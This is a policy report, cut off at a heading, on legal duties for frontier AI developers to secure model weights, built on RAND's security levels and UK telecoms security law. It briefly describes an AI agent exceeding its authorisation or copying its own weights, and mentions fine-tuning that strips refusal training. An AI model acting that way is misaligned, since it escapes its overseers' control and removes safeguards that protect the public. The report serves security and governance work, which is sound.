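# Security duties in law for frontier AI developers, and specified measures for incidents

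## Model weights, the threats to them, and the case for a legal duty

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. They determine what the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually keep the weights of their best models secret. A law can require them to protect those weights. In one design, the Act itself places a general duty on developers to prevent and remedy security compromises, such as unauthorised access to the weights. A minister or agency then makes rules that require specific measures, including some for specific types of incident. UK telecommunications law has had this structure since 2021.

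### What a thief gets

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) explains why the weights matter more than the other parts of a model. They are the product of costly computing power, data and years of research. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs. To run the model, the thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

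RAND counts five places where copies of the weights sit: the systems that train the model, the research environment where staff adapt and test it, the company's own internal deployment, the public service that answers customers' queries, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs the model independently. One forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server undoes good security everywhere else. The size of the files helps the defender, because they run to terabytes and a bulk transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a document. Most work with a model also does not require reading the full weights, so a developer can put them behind software that returns answers but does not release the file.

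A developer whose model weights are stolen has no remedy comparable to resetting stolen passwords. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when developers release a model's weights on purpose, nobody can recall every copy. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but determined ones keep copies or post them elsewhere. The same would be true of a stolen model that leaks.

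The thief can also remove the safeguards, because further training can reverse the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples can do this in minutes. The same paper argues that closed models share this weakness, since researchers carried out the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own customisation service. But a developer can monitor or close its own service, and it has no such control over a stolen copy.

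### Theft, sabotage, misuse and runaway models

Most of the literature focuses on the threat of exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. These findings are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft, though the result for the public is much the same.

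Sabotage means changing the weights in place. An attacker might do this to make a model fail, or to make it serve the attacker, while its owner goes on using it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists both exfiltration and "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of weights in its proposed framework for legislation. Controls that detect large outgoing transfers would not catch sabotage, because it doesn't involve one.

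Insiders can do either of these things, and they can also misuse a model without touching its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, describes a case in which vendors' contractors used the company's Mythos Preview model outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The case is awkward for anyone drafting a security duty, because people with valid credentials put a dangerous capability to unauthorised use without taking the weights.

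The threat can also come from the model itself. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can go beyond what its operators have authorised, and a capable one might try to copy its own weights elsewhere. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treat the wider failure of human oversight as a separate class of emergency. They judge firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. Developers have started to act on this. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026 while it built new monitoring.

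### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 2024 RAND study gave companies and governments a common scale for the security of model weights, and later work still uses it. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From these interviews and published cases, the team compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories. Many are common hacking methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, stolen passwords or badly configured access controls. Others are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The list also includes eavesdropping equipment, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

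RAND then sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), usually assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system fit to withstand the corresponding class. The team generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, then adjusted the placement with the experts. Eight of the 38 routes are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for one or both of the others.

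| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
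| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" because some of the measures it needs did not exist and might take five years to develop. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A rule that requires SL4 would therefore rest on a much less settled specification than one that requires SL2.

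The scale is also limited to theft. RAND did not study attacks on a model's integrity, so a company could reach a high level and still be open to sabotage. RAND also said its levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Others have since tried to move towards one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American government specifications for secure facilities and cryptographic equipment.

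### Where developers stand now

Most large developers now say something about weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, identifies it as a common component of the policies of twelve companies, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Naver and G42. Some developers commit to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public security commitments.

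Among these sources, Anthropic has published the most specific claims. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for weights with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of the attackers this standard covers: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list excludes states that design an attack specifically for Anthropic. The paper also criticises the company for setting no quantitative threshold for its containment measures, which leaves outsiders little to check the claim against.

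That coverage is close to SL3, and the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at about the same level in 2026. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4. The company permits only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave its network, although it enforces that limit in the network rather than in hardware, which RAND calls for. The commentary also reports three incidents from spring 2026. In March, a misconfigured system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. An undated forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, places most developers slightly lower, at SL2 to SL3. These are outside estimates that rely heavily on what companies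 choose to publish.

Anthropic updates its own security goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the version of 19 October 2026, the company repeats its aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft and says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had concentrated on how much the security measures would reduce productivity and done less work on corresponding physical controls. The company also tested a way to check that a model's outputs come from a given set of weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how such a check could lengthen the time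 a thief needs to smuggle weights out covertly from minutes or hours to days or years.

In the roadmap, Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for broadly hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027.

### Whether the law should step in

The economic case for a duty is that a developer does not bear the full cost of a theft. The developer loses revenue and its lead over competitors, but if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or to help make a biological weapon, the victims bear those losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a $50 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would save the developer an expected $20 million, which is less than its price, so the developer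 would not buy it. The expected saving for everyone, including the developer, would be $200 million, four times the price.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts the premise that developers "only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks from general-purpose AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, calls for public investment in security measures that single companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the firm's market. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for that bias. Still, the paper reports informed opinion and does not measure how much companies underspend.

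Economic models do not settle the matter either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can resemble those in information security. It also discusses an earlier model, with one AI provider and one business customer, in which weak safety regulation backfires. Its own model, which directly represents competition and bargaining between firms, does not produce this effect. Both models concern safety investment in general, so they apply to weight security only by analogy.

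One argument against a legal duty is that developers already have good reason to protect their weights, which are among the most valuable things they own and which they may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing. Anthropic's 2025 standard supports this view, since the company prepared it in anticipation of more dangerous models, and its previous model had not required it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. The paper extends RAND's scale to research know-how and finds that the lower levels match practices most frontier developers may already follow.

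Stolen weights might also become less valuable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which spending on training levels off while the cost of running a model grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a model of fixed ability, and large-scale use would still be very expensive. This would deter a commercial rival more than a state or criminal group that wants only a few dangerous answers.

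Self-interest probably gets the better companies to about SL3. It is not enough above that level, where the attackers are states and the defences slow down research. RAND warns that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience far more than the levels below it, and a company that accepts those losses alone falls behind competitors that do not. A legal duty could hold every developer to the same minimum and push the leaders higher. It could not deliver SL5 by itself, which RAND expects to require help from national security agencies. Developers also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. A sensible law would therefore require what developers can achieve themselves and commit the state to helping with the rest.

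Such a law can use three kinds of instrument. An Act, passed by the legislature, is slow to amend, so it should contain the parts meant to last: who is covered, the general duty, the regulator's powers and the penalties. Secondary rules are made by a minister or agency under a power in the Act. They bind companies just as the Act does, but officials can usually revise them faster, which suits particular security measures that may be out of date in two years. A code of practice is official guidance on how to meet a duty, and its legal weight depends on the Act behind it. A company may be allowed to depart from a code but have to explain why to the regulator. The choice between instruments matters because, as RAND points out, security frameworks fail in two opposite ways. A company can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one leads it to focus on the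 listed measures instead of its own weak points.

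## The UK telecommunications model, step by step

Before 2021, UK law required companies that ran public phone and broadband networks to take measures to protect the security and resilience of their networks and services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could enforce this duty. It came from 2011 regulations that amended the Communications Act 2003, according to the UK Parliament's explanatory notes to the Bill that replaced the duty.

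In 2018 and 2019 the UK government reviewed the supply chains of the telecoms networks. The review found that the country needed "an enhanced legislative framework" for telecoms security, according to the government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026). Parliament responded with the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, passed on 17 November 2021, which put new sections 105A to 105D into the *Communications Act 2003*. Parliament kept the idea of a broad duty, but also empowered ministers to specify measures in regulations and issue a code of practice, and gave Ofcom stronger means to check compliance. A separate part of the Act deals with equipment from high-risk vendors.

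### Four sections in two pairs

Sections 105A and 105B of the *Communications Act 2003* apply before a security incident, and sections 105C and 105D apply after one. In each pair, one section places a general duty on every provider, and the other lets a minister, the Secretary of State, require particular measures.

| Section | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 105A | Before a compromise | Requires providers to identify the risks of security compromises, reduce them and prepare for compromises |
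| 105B | Before a compromise | Lets the minister specify measures for those purposes |
| 105C | Once a compromise occurs | Requires the provider to prevent adverse effects, and to remedy or mitigate any that the network or service suffers |
| 105D | Once a compromise occurs that fits a specified description or has a specified adverse effect | Lets the minister specify measures in response |

The general duties call for measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", so the effort required depends on the risk and the circumstances. The official notes to the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* give examples of such measures under section 105A. A risk assessment would help identify risks, and separating the most sensitive controls from the rest of the network would reduce them. To prepare for security compromises, a provider might keep copies of the information its most critical functions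 need, or monitor the network for abnormal activity.

Under section 105C, the provider's duty to prevent harm is wider than its duty to repair it. The provider must try to prevent adverse effects "on the network or service or otherwise", and "or otherwise" extends the duty to harm outside the company. The duty to repair covers only the network or service itself. If criminals steal customers' data, the provider must take proportionate steps to prevent fraud against those customers, but section 105C does not oblige it to compensate them for their losses. This difference would matter more for model weights, because most of the harm from a dangerous stolen model would fall on outsiders.

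Section 105D lets the minister make regulations that set measures for a compromise "of a specified description", which might be ransomware on core equipment. The regulations can also set measures for a specified adverse effect on the network or service, such as the loss of emergency calls, whatever caused it.

### What counts as a security compromise

All four sections depend on the meaning of "security compromise", which the *Communications Act 2003* defines very broadly. For a public network or service, it means any of these:

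- anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of the network or service;
- unauthorised access to it, interference with it or exploitation of it, or anything that enables these;
- anything that compromises the confidentiality of the signals it carries;
- anything that causes those signals to be lost, altered unintentionally, or altered without the provider's permission;
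- anything connected with the network or service that compromises the confidentiality of electronically stored data;
- anything connected with it that causes such data to be lost, altered unintentionally, or altered without the permission of whoever holds them;
- anything connected with it that causes a "connected security compromise".

A connected security compromise is one that occurs in another public network or service. If an intruder uses one operator's equipment to break into a second operator's network, the event counts as a compromise for the first operator because it caused one in the second network, even if the first network still works perfectly.

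The definition of a security compromise covers events with no attacker, such as a flood or a faulty software change that cuts off a town's phones. Because it includes anything that *enables* unauthorised access, a password left on a public website arguably counts before anybody uses it. Under the official notes to the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, "exploitation" also includes misuse of a network's functions for unauthorised purposes such as espionage. A similar clause in an AI law could cover the contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, even though they took no weights.

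The exclusions protect lawful surveillance and policing. An event is not a security compromise if it results from conduct that certain enactments require or authorise. The Act names six:

- the Investigatory Powers Act 2016;
- Part 1 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013;
- the Prisons (Interference with Wireless Telegraphy) Act 2012;
- the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000;
- its Scottish counterpart of the same year;
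- the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

The exclusion also covers any other enactment so far as it serves national security, the prevention or detection of crime, the prevention of disorder, or economic well-being where this bears on national security. It extends to people who help to carry out a warrant or authorisation under these enactments, who help someone to exercise powers under prison rules, or who assist a constable or a member of the service police acting in that role. Without the exclusion, a provider that helped the police to intercept a call could be causing a security compromise.

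### The limits on ministers and the duty that remains

Under section 105B, the minister may specify a measure in regulations only if the minister considers it appropriate and proportionate for identifying, reducing or preparing for risks. Section 105D applies the same test to measures for responding to compromises. A measure for a specified type of compromise must be suited to preventing the adverse effects of that type, and a measure for a specified type of adverse effect must be suited to remedying or mitigating that effect. The UK Parliament's *Memorandum concerning the Delegated Powers in the Telecommunications (Security) Bill* sets out the government's separate cases for the powers over prevention, response and the code, for the parliamentary committee that examines such powers.

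This test applies to the minister's decision to make the rule. It does not give providers a right to argue later that a measure is disproportionate for their own networks. Only the wording of the regulations can provide that flexibility.

Sections 105B and 105D each end with a clause that leaves the matching general duty intact. A provider that has carried out every specified measure, but knows of a serious weakness that none of them covers, must still take appropriate and proportionate action. These clauses address RAND's worry about very prescriptive frameworks, provided that the regulator also looks beyond the specified measures.

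### What the 2022 Regulations require

Ministers used their new powers to make the *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022*, which took effect on 1 October 2022. Thirteen of the sixteen regulations place duties on providers. Only micro-entities, the smallest class of business in UK company law, are exempt from these duties.

Many of the duties concern "security critical functions", functions likely to have a material impact on the proper working of the whole network or service, or a material part of it. Providers must record every access to these functions, hold the records securely for at least 13 months and arrange immediate alerts for manual changes. Any account that can change these functions needs multifactor login. Before anyone makes a significant or manual change, one authorised person must propose it and another approve it. Users may have only the access that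 their authorised work strictly requires.

The Regulations also reach into the design of networks and the choice of suppliers. Providers must:

- design a network so that a compromise in one part does not affect the others, so far as this is appropriate and proportionate;
- use encryption within the network to reduce risk;
- record the risks to the network in writing at least once every 12 months;
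- take proportionate measures so that the network could, if necessary, run without people, equipment or stored data outside the UK;
- use contracts to make suppliers disclose and reduce the risks they create, and allow the provider to monitor what they do on the network.

Some of these duties fall only on companies that run networks, and others also on companies that sell services over them.

A person or committee at board level must supervise the provider's security policy. Providers must regularly test their security with the techniques real attackers use, and as far as practicable, the staff who respond to attacks should not know in advance how the testers will proceed. Providers must also reduce the risk of unauthorised conduct by their own people.

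Most regulations open with a broad duty to take appropriate and proportionate measures, then state that it "includes in particular" a list of narrower duties. This wording allows much of the flexibility that the Act's test for ministers does not guarantee. A few rules are absolute. Tools that monitor a network in real time, or analyse the content of signals, must not be accessible from, or located on equipment in, Iran, North Korea, China or Russia. Nobody in those countries may receive or use a permission that would let them cause a security compromise.

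The Regulations require a provider to install a software patch within a period that suits the severity of the risk. If the provider thinks that more than 14 days is appropriate, someone at a suitable level of governance must make that decision and record it in writing. This avoids a fixed deadline that could force a provider to install an untested patch, but still makes it hard for a delay to go unnoticed.

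### Which rules apply to particular incidents

Section 105D is the obvious precedent for AI rules about specific incidents, so it matters how ministers have used it. The *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* cite sections 105B and 105D, along with a general section on making regulations, as their legal basis. They do not state which power each regulation was made under, so a reader has to work it out from the wording. A rule under section 105D must apply when a specified kind of compromise occurs, or when a compromise has a specified kind of effect, and only regulation 15 clearly fits that description.

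Regulation 15 deals with compromises that may spread. When a provider suffers a compromise that it thinks may cause a connected compromise in another company's network or service, it must give that company information about the compromise, so far as is appropriate and proportionate. Unless the business concerned consents, the recipient may use information about that business only to guard against compromises or limit their effects, and may keep it only as long as necessary. The company at risk can also ask the first provider for help with the measures that the Regulations require of it, and the first provider must give proportionate assistance. The company at risk must ask for this help if it is necessary to reduce the risk to its own network.

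This "specified description" is very broad. It depends on what a compromise may lead to, and it treats ransomware, a stolen password and a failed update alike. The required measures, sharing information and giving assistance, are just as general.

Regulation 9 contains more detail about incidents, but its duties apply before one happens. Providers must have procedures for:

- promptly identifying a compromise and assessing its severity, impact and likely cause;
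- blocking signals that could spread it to another network;
- removing unauthorised users from security critical functions as soon as reasonably possible;
- replacing damaged information from backup copies.

Providers must also be able to prepare a written plan if they cannot take steps to prevent adverse effects within 14 days, counting from the day the compromise occurs. The plan must set out how and when they will take those steps. Regulation 9 belongs with the preparatory measures under section 105B because a company could breach it without ever suffering an attack. Ofcom (2026) treated it as preparatory in a case about BT's handling of emergency calls, finding that BT had breached both regulation 9 and the part of section 105A on preparing for compromises. Once an incident is under way, the duty to contain and repair it comes mainly from section 105C.

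Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments drew the special attention of both Houses to the Regulations because they required elucidation, according to the UK Parliament's *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 Work package* (2022). Section 105D of the *Communications Act 2003* was still the same in September 2026. A drafter can therefore borrow the power from telecoms law, but will find almost no worked examples of measures for a named type of incident, such as the theft of a particular kind of data or the takeover of an administrator's account.

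### The code of practice

The Telecommunications Security Code of Practice, issued by the government in December 2022, is the most detailed part of the model and contains 258 measures. Sections 105E to 105I of the *Communications Act 2003* set out how ministers make such a code and its legal effect. The minister must publish a draft, consult Ofcom and the affected providers, and lay the draft before Parliament, where either House can reject it within 40 days.

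Departing from the code does not in itself break the law, but courts and Ofcom must take its relevant provisions into account. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that a provider has departed from the code, it can direct the provider to confirm or deny this and give reasons. The UK government accepts that a company can meet its duties through technical solutions other than those in the code. In practice, a provider must be ready to justify taking another route, but has little to explain if it follows the code.

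The code divides providers into three tiers by relevant turnover. Tier 1 starts at £1 billion and tier 2 at £50 million. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* keeps these thresholds. Ofcom counted seven providers in tier 1 and 31 in tier 2 at the end of September 2025. Smaller companies, in tier 3, do not have to follow the code, but they are still subject to the general duties and, unless they are micro-entities, to the Regulations.

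Each measure has a date, and the easier ones come first. ISPreview's *New UK Telecoms and Internet Security Code to Go Live in October* (2022) lists the dates for tier 1:

| Measures | Date for tier 1 |
|---|---|
| Most straightforward and least costly in resources | 31 March 2024 |
| Relatively low in complexity and resources | 31 March 2025 |
| More complex and demanding | 31 March 2027 |
| Most complex and demanding | 31 March 2028 |

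Tier 2 companies had an extra year, until 31 March 2025, to implement the simplest measures. Their other deadlines were the same as for tier 1. The code makes no allowance for a company that grows into a higher tier after a deadline has passed. Three providers entered tier 2 during Ofcom's reporting year, and Ofcom had to improvise by spreading its requests to them over several years. A turnover threshold for AI developers could produce the same problem quickly, because their revenues can multiply within a year.

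### Results and costs

Ofcom publishes the main evidence on how providers are doing. Its second security report covers October 2024 to September 2025, by which time Ofcom had assessed the first 67 of the code's 258 measures. Providers kept better track of equipment near the end of its life, and Ofcom believes that in many cases they did this more effectively because of the Act. Around half of tier 1 providers regularly tested whether they could restore their systems from backups. Procedures for managing incidents had also matured.

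Each of the main weaknesses was more common in tier 1 than in tier 2. Just under half of tier 1 and a tenth of tier 2 may not have applied the supply-chain measures properly when their supplier was itself a regulated telecoms provider. Some suppliers refused the necessary oversight, and some buyers trusted their supplier too much. More than half of tier 1 and a quarter of tier 2 appeared to find it uneconomic or impractical to test new equipment properly before signing a contract. About half of tier 1 and a tenth of tier 2 were likely to miss the dates for controls on who can access systems. Tier 1 has only seven companies, so half of it is three or four, about as many as a tenth of tier 2. Ofcom judged that none of this yet justified a formal investigation.

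It is harder to tell whether networks have become safer. Reported incidents fell from 1,526 to 625 in a year, almost entirely because companies reported fewer "resilience incidents" such as hardware failures and cut cables. Ofcom links much of the drop to the move from copper phone lines to internet-based calls, because faults on the old network now affect fewer customers and more often fall below the reporting threshold. Changes in how some companies rank incidents also contributed. Reports of cyberattacks rose from eight to nine, and four of the nine probably did not need reporting. Ofcom doubts that such a low number reflects reality and is looking into it.

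Ofcom analysed incidents from the first two years and found that some providers had patched slowly enough for attackers to exploit known flaws, despite the rule on patches. At least one provider blocked legitimate traffic while defending itself, a risk to consider when prescribing a response in advance. Ofcom's main concern in 2025 was Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that spied on targets in about 80 countries through known vulnerabilities and old equipment still in service. Ofcom's contacts with the major providers showed that some needed to get better at searching for intruders already inside their networks.

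The duty to respond has hardly been tested in enforcement. Ofcom opened a case against the phone company Vonage partly under section 105C, but decided it under an older condition on access to emergency services. Ofcom used no enforcement powers under the 2021 Act during the year.

Evidence on cost is thin. ISPreview reported that, before the original code took effect, operators warned that replacing equipment in customers' homes would be extremely expensive, and the government dropped the suggestion that they do it at no extra charge. Ofcom later found that providers had invested significantly, and smaller ones told it that compliance costs were causing them financial difficulties. When the UK government surveyed tier 1 and tier 2 companies about the cost of a revised code, it received seven replies. That is a weak basis for estimating costs across dozens of affected companies, and those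 that replied may not be typical.

### Revising the code and reviewing the Act

The government began consulting on that revision in August 2025. It wanted to cover technologies that had spread since 2022, such as eSIMs and network automation, and to reflect attacks on American telecoms networks by hackers linked to hostile states. Thirty organisations responded. According to the government, some complained that Ofcom's monitoring pushed them towards a "checklist" approach, although the code encourages them to consider their risks as a whole. The government replied that Ofcom has to collect this information because the law requires it to report annually on how far providers follow the code. Even with a general duty in the Act, companies can evidently still treat the code's measures as their real obligation if the regulator mostly asks about those measures.

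Respondents also disagreed about how detailed the code should be, with some companies asking for more detail and others for less on several of the same passages. Ofcom notes that the code contains no explicit recommendations on physical or personnel security, even though there were threats and damage to telephone exchanges and fibre ducts during the year. The Act and the Regulations cover those risks only at a high level. A code for model weights would need to cover them, because RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery and break-ins.

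The government laid the revised code before Parliament in June 2026, after making several concessions that the trade body Comms Council UK (2026) reported to its members. It dropped a proposed intrusion-detection measure for signalling, the messages networks exchange to connect calls and locate phones, and moved the deadlines for many new measures to December 2029. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Telecoms* (2026), expected the code to take effect around mid-July unless either House objected. On that timetable, the revision would have taken almost eleven months from the start of consultation and come more than three and a half years after the original code. AI developers' systems and the attacks on them change faster than that, so an AI code would need either a quicker procedure or measures general enough to last.

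Section 14 of the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* also requires ministers to review the regime and publish reports on its impact and effectiveness at least every five years, with the first due by 16 November 2026. The government opened its *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness* (2026) on 17 August and closed it on 12 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government inquiry into Telecommunications Security Act 2021 sections 1 to 13* (2026). That left the government five weeks to analyse the answers and publish the report, which it does not appear to have done yet.

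## Deciding who is covered and what must be protected

The UK telecoms law applies to companies that provide a public network or service, which is easy to determine. No equally clear test exists for who counts as a frontier AI developer, so an AI security law has to provide one. It also has to specify which of the developer's assets need protection and whether the duty still applies when those assets are abroad.

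### Compute, money, capability or designation

To decide which developers are covered, lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The US state laws on frontier AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25, a tenth as much. A law can also use company size. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer a threshold based on spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Other laws could cover any developer whose model has a dangerous capability, or let a minister designate companies by name.

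Three invented companies show how much the choice matters. Giant earns $20 billion a year from a chatbot and trains its models with 5 × 10^26 operations. Stealth has investors but no product. It is spending $2 billion this year and has trained a model as large as Giant's, but has not yet tested what the model can do. Lean earns $100 million and spends $300 million. It used only 4 × 10^25 operations to train a small model that, like Giant's, is good enough at finding software flaws to help serious attackers.

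| Trigger | Giant | Stealth | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | In | In | Out |
| 10^25 training operations | In | In | In |
| Revenue above $500 million | In | Out | Out |
| Research spending above $1 billion | In | In | Out |
| Dangerous capability | In | Unknown until someone tests | In |
| Designation | In once named | In once named | In once named |

Revenue is the weakest of these tests for deciding which developers must secure their model weights. Stealth's weights may be worth as much to a thief as Giant's, and Stealth probably has fewer security staff.

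Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the duty can apply before there is anything to steal. But it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. California's earlier Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research showed models above that line were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The number was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics expected it to cover ordinary models too as computing became cheaper, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

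A compute threshold can also miss capable models, and this problem appeared almost at once. OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding. Training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, which would put it below the threshold. This is a serious gap for a security duty, because a smaller model is a smaller file to steal and is cheaper for the thief to run.

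People can disagree even about how to count the computing power used to train a model. A drafter must decide whether to include the computing power that generated artificial training data, whether a run that crashed and restarted counts twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Each answer gives companies a way to stay just under the threshold, and two states with the same threshold could reach different results for the same model if they count differently.

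A capability trigger most closely matches the dangers the law is meant to address, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. The trigger can also come too late for security. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a thief can copy the weights before anyone has tested the model.

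### Why regulate the company

Under a company-based law, coverage depends on characteristics of the developer, and the duties apply to its activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drugs are approved one at a time, since a manufacturer's later actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has been shipped. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking.

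Protecting model weights may be the best case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that rules should apply to developers rather than individual models. Staff vetting, login systems and network monitoring operate across the whole company, and an intruder who gets in through a minor project can move on to the most valuable one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that fails to screen new employees, one of whom sabotages its safety systems. A rule about a particular model's properties would not address that failure. They also imagine a developer with two models, a capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. A thief could take both, even though neither may look alarming alone.

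A spending threshold is also easier to maintain, because the list of companies that spend $1 billion changes more slowly than the models do, and legislators can follow it without technical help. The sample wording includes *planned* spending, so it would cover a fast-growing developer in the year it grows. This would avoid some of the trouble Ofcom had with telecoms providers that entered a higher tier after its deadlines had passed.

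The spending test's weakness is that it misses Lean. Lowering the threshold to $300 million would cover Lean, but also many companies whose models nobody would bother to steal. It makes more sense to keep the threshold high and let the minister or regulator designate a smaller developer on evidence that its model is about as dangerous as those of the covered companies. The law should add together the spending of companies in the same group, or a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries.

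A developer should stay covered until it has securely deleted its model weights or transferred them to another covered company, or until the regulator agrees that they no longer need protection. Spending is a bad guide to when the duty should end, because a developer that runs out of money still holds the weights it trained and may have dismissed the people who guarded them.

### Weights, methods and other people's copies

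The core asset is any set of weights that the developer has not published. This includes the weights of models that customers use only through a service, and of models that only the developer's own staff use, which may be its most capable. It should also include the partial copies that developers save during training and versions from before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests, which a thief might prefer.

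A large developer may also have hundreds of minor models, and guarding them all as strictly as its best one would waste money. Once the law covers the whole company, a compute or capability threshold can determine which weights need the strictest measures. A mistake in setting the threshold then does less damage, because the general duty still applies to everything below it.

Training code and methods are harder to define. A rival that steals them may be able to train an equally good model, and researchers at RAND have already extended its security scale to cover them. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a legal description of the most dangerous algorithmic secrets would be difficult to write in advance and could show foreign adversaries what to look for. The Act could instead require each developer to keep a confidential register of the methods it considers most sensitive, which the regulator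 could inspect. Because much of this knowledge is in employees' heads, the duty can reasonably govern who learns it and where they write it down, but cannot ensure that it is contained as well as a file could be.

Cloud hosts, contractors and outside evaluators may also hold copies of a developer's model weights. The simplest rule makes the developer responsible for every copy it shares and requires it to set security terms by contract, as the UK telecoms regulations do for providers and their suppliers. But in Ofcom's experience, some suppliers refused the oversight that providers needed. A cloud company can be larger than the developer whose weights it hosts and may also refuse the developer's terms, so the regulator should be able to deal with the cloud company directly.

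An evaluator with ten staff and a full copy of the weights is as good a target as the developer, but any exemption for small businesses would exempt it. The duty on custodians should therefore apply to anyone who holds a copy, whatever their size. The law should also discourage unnecessary copies, since evaluators can usually work through an interface without holding the weights themselves.

### Weights the developer publishes

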